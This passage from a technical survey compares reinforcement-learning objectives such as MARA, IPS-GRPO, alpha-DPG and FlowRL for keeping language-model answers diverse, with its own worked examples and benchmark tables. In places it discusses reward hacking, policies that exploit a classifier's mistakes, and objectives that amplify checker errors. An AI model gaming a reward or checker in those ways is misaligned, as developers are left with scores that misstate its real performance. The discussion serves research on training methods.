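| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Clip-Cov, which leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of each update, ended with the highest accuracy and one of the lowest entropies, and it kept 96% of its strategies. GTPO's entropy also fell close to zero, but the method lost the most strategies and had the lowest pass@64.

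The accuracy results are poor evidence that Clip-Cov is the best method. Most of its lead over GRPO comes from solving six more problems on three small competition tests, and each method had only one run. In the larger model, KL-Cov had the best average, at 35.7%, while Clip-Cov scored 28.6% at its last checkpoint before training failed.

Retention was a better predictor of performance under repeated sampling. Methods that kept more strategies generally had a higher pass@64 at both sizes, but with only five or six methods per size, this could be a coincidence.

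Wrong responses had higher average token entropy than correct ones for every method, including on problems where the same model produced both. Removing errors alone should therefore lower entropy. *ACPO* (2026) compared correct and wrong solutions to the same AIME problems and found a possible reason. Their entropy was similar until the first mistake and higher in the wrong solutions afterward, so some of the extra uncertainty results from the error rather than causing it.

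Error removal does not fully explain the loss of diversity. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, their model assigned higher probabilities to both its correct and its wrong responses, and the gap between the two narrowed.

### Causes other than the objective

A trained model can be less diverse than its base model for reasons that have nothing to do with the optimum of the final objective. One possible cause is the taste of the people who rate responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They model the learned reward as

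$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the target distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Equally good answers no longer keep their reference proportions, because the exponent is greater than 1 and increases the share of those that were already more common. To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

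With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. In the five-answer example, the shares of the valid answers A, B and C would change from 20%, 44% and 36% to 0.4%, 79% and 21%, even though all three are equally good. But the estimate uses log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, then for 100-token responses the equivalent $\alpha$ is 0.0057, the exponent is only 1.06, and the three shares barely change. The estimate's rating scale may also differ from that of a trained reward model.

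A preference for probable text isn't necessarily a bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. The HelpSteer result is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. When a program gives the rewards in RLVR, typicality bias can explain narrowing only through earlier training on human preferences.

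As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of an ordinary request. The probabilities may not be the cause of this increase. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for many answers. When the models could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. With both prompts, the trained models could still produce answers that they rarely gave when asked for one, so part of the apparent loss depends on the prompt.

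Supervised fine-tuning is another cause. If the data has one response per prompt, the policy that best fits it is deterministic, as it was for MMPO's complete loss. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and were then trained on data from more sources. They regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that the range of sources matters, but the two datasets also differed in other ways.

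SFT can also make a later training stage look more harmful than it is. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), increasing SFT from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data lowered token entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats, while pass@64 stayed between 90% and 93% across the checkpoints. The damage appeared only during GRPO, when pass@10 in the model with the most SFT fell from 53% to 18% between steps 50 and 200. Anyone who measured pass@k only before and after GRPO would have attributed the drop to GRPO alone.

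Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's, can also reduce the diversity of responses. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers made responses to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperature. People usually run base models without a template and chat models with one, so comparing the two directly mixes the effects of format and training. But format doesn't explain everything. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity generally didn't recover.

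### Isolating the objective's share

To measure the effect of the objective alone, an experiment has to start every run from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and training data, and change only the objective. Evaluation should use the same template, temperature, token limit and number of samples for every run. Each objective needs several runs because a single run can settle on one answer by chance.

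The comparison should also use checkpoints with the same single-attempt accuracy. Otherwise, the more accurate model will look less diverse simply because it makes fewer different mistakes. It also has less to gain from repeated attempts. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Think model's accuracy by 0.4 points and the base model's by 24, but the Think model was already at 93% and could have gained at most 7.

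Karouzos and colleagues report one comparison at equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and majority voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. Because the two models were equally accurate, this is good evidence that diversity is useful, but they had different training data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the training objectives.

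*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares EP-GRPO and GTPO runs that used the same starting model and data and reached nearly equal accuracy on MATH500, at 61.4% and 61.0%. EP-GRPO kept 99.9% of its solution strategies and GTPO kept 83.7%. Their pass@64 scores were 93.2% and 85.6%. Each method was run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both methods learn from the same right-or-wrong reward and differ largely in how they turn it into updates, so the gap may come from the update rule rather than the optimal policy.

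Separating the effects of the objective and the update rule requires varying both. For example, a researcher could train with an ordinary gradient and a natural gradient at each of two values of $\beta$. If diversity at equal accuracy changes with $\beta$ under both update rules, the objective causes that change. If it changes mainly with the update rule, a different objective may not fix the problem.

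## Changing the objective so that several answers survive

If the objective narrows a model's range of answers, a developer has to change the objective so that a different policy is optimal, because adjusting the updates doesn't change the optimum. Most of the remedies below either keep valid answers in the reference policy's proportions or make them about equally likely. H-DPO instead narrows the distribution on purpose.

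### Extra reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which follows from the ratio formula for the target distribution. By that formula, a rare answer ends up as probable as a common one if it earns enough extra reward to make up for its lower reference probability. MARA sets a threshold for a good answer and chooses an *anchor* $z$, the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every good answer then gets the reward

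$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and the other answers keep their original rewards. In the target distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ now cancels, so every good answer has the same weight, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$.

In the five-answer example with equal rewards, the valid answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so B is the anchor. At $\beta = 0.1$, A gets $0.1 \ln(0.22/0.10)$, or 0.079, in extra reward, and C gets $0.1 \ln(0.22/0.18)$, or 0.020. These small additions change the optimal shares from 20%, 44% and 36% to one third each. The wrong answers, D and E, together have about 0.003%.

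MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold. Under graded rewards with a threshold of 0.9, A, B and C are equally likely at every $\beta$, even at $\beta = 0.01$, where the ordinary target gives A a probability of 99.98%. This protects good answers from small errors in a learned reward, but A gets no extra probability even if it really is better.

For a good answer, the new reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus $\beta \ln \pi(y)$. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for good answers and keeps the penalty for bad ones. An ordinary entropy bonus also rewards nonsense, which MARA avoids as long as the threshold excludes nonsensical answers.

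But the method equalizes probability across texts rather than kinds of answer, so, like preference matching, it gives more probability to answers that have more acceptable wordings. The extra reward can also become very large for long responses. Two correct 1,000-token solutions could easily differ by 50 nats in reference log-probability. The less probable one would then get 5 extra units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$, five times the reward for being correct, but only 0.05 at $\beta = 0.001$.

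GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on the task where ordinary training had collapsed onto a single number, either 1 or 2. Many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often and followed the required format just as well. Since MARA changes only the reward, this is good evidence that the original target contributed to the collapse.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 10,000 WildChat prompts with a learned reward. Here they set the threshold at a high percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table shows results on the *NoveltyBench* prompts, with ten samples per prompt. RLOO is the algorithm that MARA modified. The quality scores come from a reward model that was not used in training.

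| Training | Quality score | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and made wording more varied. The evidence that it also made meaning more varied is weaker. Embedding diversity did not rise, and only the forward-KL version gave noticeably more distinct answers. The reverse-KL version's lead in distinct answers was smaller than the standard error of about 0.25.

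The chemistry test used a language model that writes molecules as strings. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether a planning program could find a way to make the molecule. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard algorithm for this task. The difference was statistically significant in two of four comparisons. MARA did not find more varied chemical structures overall, and in one comparison its molecules covered 59 separate structural regions while REINVENT's covered 67.

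### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues proposed *inverse probability scaling*, which divides the reward for each *outcome* by that outcome's current probability. This cancels the frequency factor that makes gradient ascent favor common answers. An outcome is the final result of a response, such as a diagram or a program, and many different responses can share one outcome.

The new optimum follows from the update rule, in which each outcome's logit $z_i$ changes by $p_i$ times its advantage. Inverse scaling replaces the reward $r_i$ with $r_i/p_i$ but treats this value as fixed when taking the gradient, which gives

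$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The updates stop when $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that these idealized updates converge to that distribution. In the five-answer example, equal rewards give A, B and C one third each, and graded rewards give them 35.7%, 32.1% and 32.1%.

Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward only weakly favors quality when poor answers get partial credit. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones have rewards of 0.1 each, the poor ones together get 91% of the probability. The method is therefore safer when rewards are either 0 or 1.

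IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. Suppose eight responses are all correct, six with outcome A and two with outcome B. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for A and 4 for B, and their average over the group is 2. Each A response has an advantage of −0.67 and each B response has +2, so training lowers the probability of A even though A is correct. If all eight responses give A, every advantage is zero, so training on that group does not make B more likely again.

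The estimate also removes only part of the bias against very rare answers. An outcome with a 2% probability appears in 28% of groups of 16, while one with a 50% probability appears in almost all of them. The rare outcome therefore receives, on average, 28% as much credit as the common one, compared with 4% under ordinary training.

In one test, a policy moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks. GRPO settled on one peak, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and ended up 89% closer than GRPO to the reward-proportional distribution. In a four-dimensional version with 16 peaks, it was only 29% closer. In the earlier grid with two endpoints, IPS-GRPO kept reaching both but used only a few of the paths to each, because it preserves variety only among the outcomes it counts, which here are endpoints rather than paths.

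Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on *HypoSpace*, the benchmark that lists every valid answer, and drew separate samples for each test problem. The model found a much larger share of the valid answers when trained with IPS-GRPO.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Arrangements of blocks | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

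These results are the strongest evidence for any method in this section, because the benchmark counts correct answers exactly. But they don't include the model before training, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from keeping answers and how much from adding new ones.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, recovery on the cause-and-effect task ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, with no clear trend. The best setting used groups of 16 and treated any frequency below 20% as 20%. Outcomes that appeared once were therefore scaled by the same amount as those that appeared three times, so this version mostly held back dominant answers.

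IPS-GRPO also found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT. With the easier synthesis requirement, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 molecules at a reward threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, and 1,580 at 0.85, compared with 418. With the stricter requirement and a threshold of 0.80, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. This suggests that REINVENT was failing to learn the task, which is a different problem from losing variety. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the test, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules under a similar requirement. That version used another protein, combined the scores differently and allowed twice as many evaluations, so we can't use the two sets of results to rank MARA against IPS-GRPO.

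It is also unclear how much of the molecule result comes from inverse scaling. If each molecule counts as its own outcome and a batch contains few repeats, nearly all the frequencies are equal, so the scaling has almost no effect. The comparison also replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO.

The same problem affects text. Two long solutions are almost never identical, so IPS-GRPO needs a rule for when they count as the same outcome. *HypoSpace* supplies exact rules for diagrams and block arrangements. For stories or proofs, a developer would need a classifier, which makes mistakes.

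### Aiming at the filtered model directly

Reverse KL can't serve as an objective for reaching the filtered model, but Dymetman notes that forward KL can, because it averages only over valid responses. The simplest way to reduce forward KL is to sample from the reference policy, discard wrong responses and fine-tune on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the model can overfit this fixed set of samples, and that on hard problems most samples are discarded.

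Their own method, $\alpha$-DPG, samples from the current policy. A parameter $\alpha$ selects a measure of distance between forward KL ($\alpha = 0$) and reverse KL ($\alpha$ approaching 1). Each response earns

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right)$$

where $p_*$ is the filtered model and $M$ is a cap, set to 10 in their experiments. A wrong response always earns −1, because $p_*$ gives it zero probability. A correct response earns more when the policy underproduces it.

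For example, suppose the policy gives a correct answer one tenth of the probability that the filtered model gives it. The first term inside the parentheses, raised to its power, is then 10 at $\alpha = 0$, 3.2 at 0.5, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.002 at 0.999. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, all correct responses receive almost the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At $\alpha = 0$, the ratio exactly cancels the frequency factor in the gradient until the ratio reaches the cap. This calculation uses the probability of each individual text, so it needs no rule for matching outcomes, unlike inverse probability scaling.

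Computing $p_*(y)$ requires the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this rate during training from four responses per problem. Estimating it in advance from 128 responses gave no clear improvement.

They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 10,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of 200 unseen problems that each method solved with one attempt and with 256 attempts.

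| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with extra credit for improbable proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.95$ | 68.6 | 84.5 |

Raising $\alpha$ improves pass@1, the chance of success on one attempt, but lowers coverage at most steps. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the model gets about four fifths of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and loses one problem at 256 attempts, compared with 11 for GRPO.

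The evidence that $\alpha$-DPG beats the simpler options is thin. At its best, it covers only three more problems than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. Giving extra credit for improbable proofs matches the coverage of $\alpha = 0.9$, with a slightly higher pass@1. Kruszewski and colleagues also tested only one model on one kind of task. $\alpha$-DPG does offer a single setting that moves smoothly between accuracy and coverage.

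Their paper attributes the lost diversity to the choice of divergence, not to the target. The choice can matter because a restricted model's best fit differs between divergences, or because gradient ascent takes a different route under each one. They suggest starting training with a low $\alpha$ and gradually raising it, which could separate these explanations. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at the high value throughout, the route affects diversity.

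Changing the divergence to the filtered model differs from changing or weakening the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the penalty, reverse its direction or reduce it over time. These changes can raise pass@k, but according to *SAGE* they often destabilize training and lead to reward hacking or a lower pass@1.

### Flow-based objectives

Generative Flow Networks, or GFlowNets, learn to build objects step by step and to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. A network trained this way would choose an answer with reward 2 twice as often as one with reward 1. The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid that enters at the start and divides at each choice until it reaches the finished objects.

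Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt this idea to language models, using the exponential of the reward instead of the reward itself. Their basic loss for a response is

$$\big(\ln Z + \ln \pi(y) - b\,r(y)\big)^2$$

where a small added network learns $Z$ for each prompt and $b$ controls how strongly reward matters. The loss is zero for every response when $\pi(y) = e^{b\,r(y)}/Z$. Zhu and colleagues then multiply this target by the reference policy, which gives the same target distribution as a reverse-KL penalty of strength $1/b$. With their setting of $b = 15$, that strength is about 0.067. The version with a reference policy therefore has the same optimum as ordinary KL-regularized training, and with equal rewards it keeps the reference proportions.

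The loss they actually train on makes two more changes. It divides the log-probabilities by the response's length and standardizes the rewards within each group:

$$\left(\ln Z + \frac{1}{|y|}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - b\,\hat r(y)\right)^2$$

When half the responses in a group are correct, $\hat r$ is about +1 for correct ones and −1 for wrong ones. Training stops long before reaching zero loss, which in this case would require a gap of 30 nats per token between correct and wrong responses, or 30,000 nats for 1,000-token responses.

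During training, the reward term dominates. If a correct response has moved 0.05 nats per token from the reference policy, that shift changes an error of 15 by only 0.3%. The update is close to an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline, and it does very little to restore the proportions of correct answers. Length normalization keeps long responses from destabilizing training, but it removes most of the reason to expect a diverse result.

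Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL was more accurate than the standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL solved an average of 48.4% of problems across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.0% with PPO and 32.5% with GRPO, though FlowRL was ten points behind GRPO on one of the six tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, pass@16 was 56.3% for FlowRL, 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO.

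The FlowRL paper measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of solutions to AIME competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. But the ratings covered all responses, and even the larger FlowRL model solved only 22–24% of these problems, so most of the rated variety was probably among wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues found no such advantage. In their two-dimensional grid, FlowRL collapsed onto one peak and was exactly as far from the target as GRPO. On the three *HypoSpace* tasks, it recovered 12.8%, 26.9% and 10.7% of the valid answers, less than GRPO on the first two and slightly more on the third.

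Sinha and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned FlowRL as carefully as their own. Still, their tests count distinct correct answers, so they are better evidence on this question than a language model's rating of answers that were mostly wrong. The weak restoring force in the final loss also fits their result. FlowRL may improve accuracy, but there is little reason to choose it for keeping correct answers varied.

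### Rewards for sets of answers

The methods so far score one response at a time. A *set-level reward* scores several responses to the same prompt together, so it can reward diversity directly. Paul Christiano favored this approach in the exchange with Korbak about deterministic models.

A simple version draws $k$ responses and counts the different valid answers among them. If valid answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected reward is

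$$\sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

Each term grows more slowly as its probability rises, so for $k \ge 2$ the optimal policy divides its probability evenly among the valid answers. In the five-answer example with $k = 2$, an even split among A, B and C scores 1.67, the reference proportions score 1.64, and always answering B scores 1. The reward therefore strongly discourages collapse but only slightly favors an even split over the reference proportions.

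Under a pass@k reward, a set of responses earns 1 if any of them is correct, so once a policy is always correct, repeating one answer scores as well as giving many. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean tests, training on pass@k raised the model's pass@1 only from 55.3% to 55.9% and its pass@256 only from 86.5% to 87.5%.

Training must also divide a set's reward among its responses. One common method gives each response the amount by which the set's reward would fall without it. If a set contains six copies of A and one copy each of B and C, then B and C receive 1 each, while every copy of A receives 0, the same as a wrong answer. Adding a separate reward for correctness avoids this problem.

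Set-level rewards have had some success in designing molecules. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* found a better trade-off between usefulness and diversity than with GRPO, and the diversity reward worked even with small groups. Chemistry has standard measures of how similar two molecules are. For text, GX-Chen and colleagues describe methods that use a semantic classifier. A policy trained against a classifier can learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by changing the names in a story, so the similarity measure needs as much scrutiny as the reward.

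### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some tasks benefit from a narrower policy. H-DPO uses the same two terms as Soft Preference Learning but multiplies the weight of the entropy bonus by a factor $s$ below 1. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/s}\, e^{r(y)/(s\beta)}$$

With $s = 0.8$ and equal rewards, A, B and C have shares of 17%, 46% and 36% instead of 20%, 44% and 36%. Smaller values of $s$ sharpen the distribution further. The only change to DPO's loss is that the trained policy's log-probabilities are multiplied by $s$.

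H-DPO is meant to prevent a fitted model from spreading probability over the poor responses between good ones. The H-DPO paper reports better results than DPO on several tasks, including higher pass@k on mathematics. Lower entropy can raise pass@k if it removes more errors than solutions, so the gain doesn't show how many different solutions remain. For example, if sharpening raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 8%, pass@10 rises from 40% to 57%.

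### When the checker is wrong

The main risk of making answers equally likely is amplifying the checker's mistakes on rare outputs. Suppose the checker in the five-answer example also accepts a wrong output that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. The filtered model produces it about twice in a million, but MARA's target assigns it a probability of 25%, the same as A, B and C. At $\beta = 0.1$, MARA would add 1.23 to its reward, which is more than a correct answer normally receives.

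Inverse probability scaling has the same optimum and can produce large updates toward it. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group give the same correct answer, and the checker wrongly accepts the eighth. Under GRPO, all eight get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Under IPS-GRPO, the wrong response has an advantage of +6 and each correct one has −0.86.

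An error this rare may never appear in the training samples, which gives some protection. But weak unit tests can accept many wrong programs, which together may be common enough to appear there. If the tests accept 10 correct programs and 30 wrong ones, a policy that gives all 40 equal probability is wrong 75% of the time.

A KL penalty is not a complete safeguard either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) concludes that the penalty does not solve the problem when a learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. MARA weakens this protection further because it cancels the penalty on improbable responses that pass the threshold.

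Neither MARA's nor IPS-GRPO's experiments tested a deliberately faulty checker. MARA's chat test is mildly reassuring, since quality rose according to a reward model not used in training. A developer can also cap the extra reward. Adding $c$ to an answer's reward multiplies its weight in the target by $e^{c/\beta}$, so a cap of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ limits the increase to about sevenfold. The responses with the largest additions are most worth checking by hand.

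### Choosing an objective for a task

| Task | Objective to try first | What to avoid | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | Average reward or a weak KL penalty; H-DPO if the data are preferences | MARA and IPS-GRPO, since a second accepted answer is probably an error | Accuracy on one attempt |
| Several distinct solutions | IPS-GRPO if a program can match outcomes; otherwise $\alpha$-DPG | Average reward alone, which has no preference among correct solutions | Number of different correct solutions, plus a manual check of rare ones |
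| Open-ended writing | Soft Preference Learning; a set-level reward if the similarity measure is reliable | A very small $\beta$ with a learned reward | Human ratings of quality and groups of meaning over many samples |

MARA is an alternative for the second and third tasks when the reference policy strongly favors one good answer. Soft Preference Learning and $\alpha$-DPG depend on the proportions in the reference policy, so they are less effective for an answer that was very rare there.

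A hard problem with one correct answer belongs in the second row if the user can check many attempts, because trying different approaches then makes it more likely that one succeeds. In the Lean tests, the starting model caught up with GRPO at about 16 attempts. Someone who checks one proof per problem would do better with GRPO or a high $\alpha$, while someone who can check hundreds would do better with an $\alpha$ of about 0.25.
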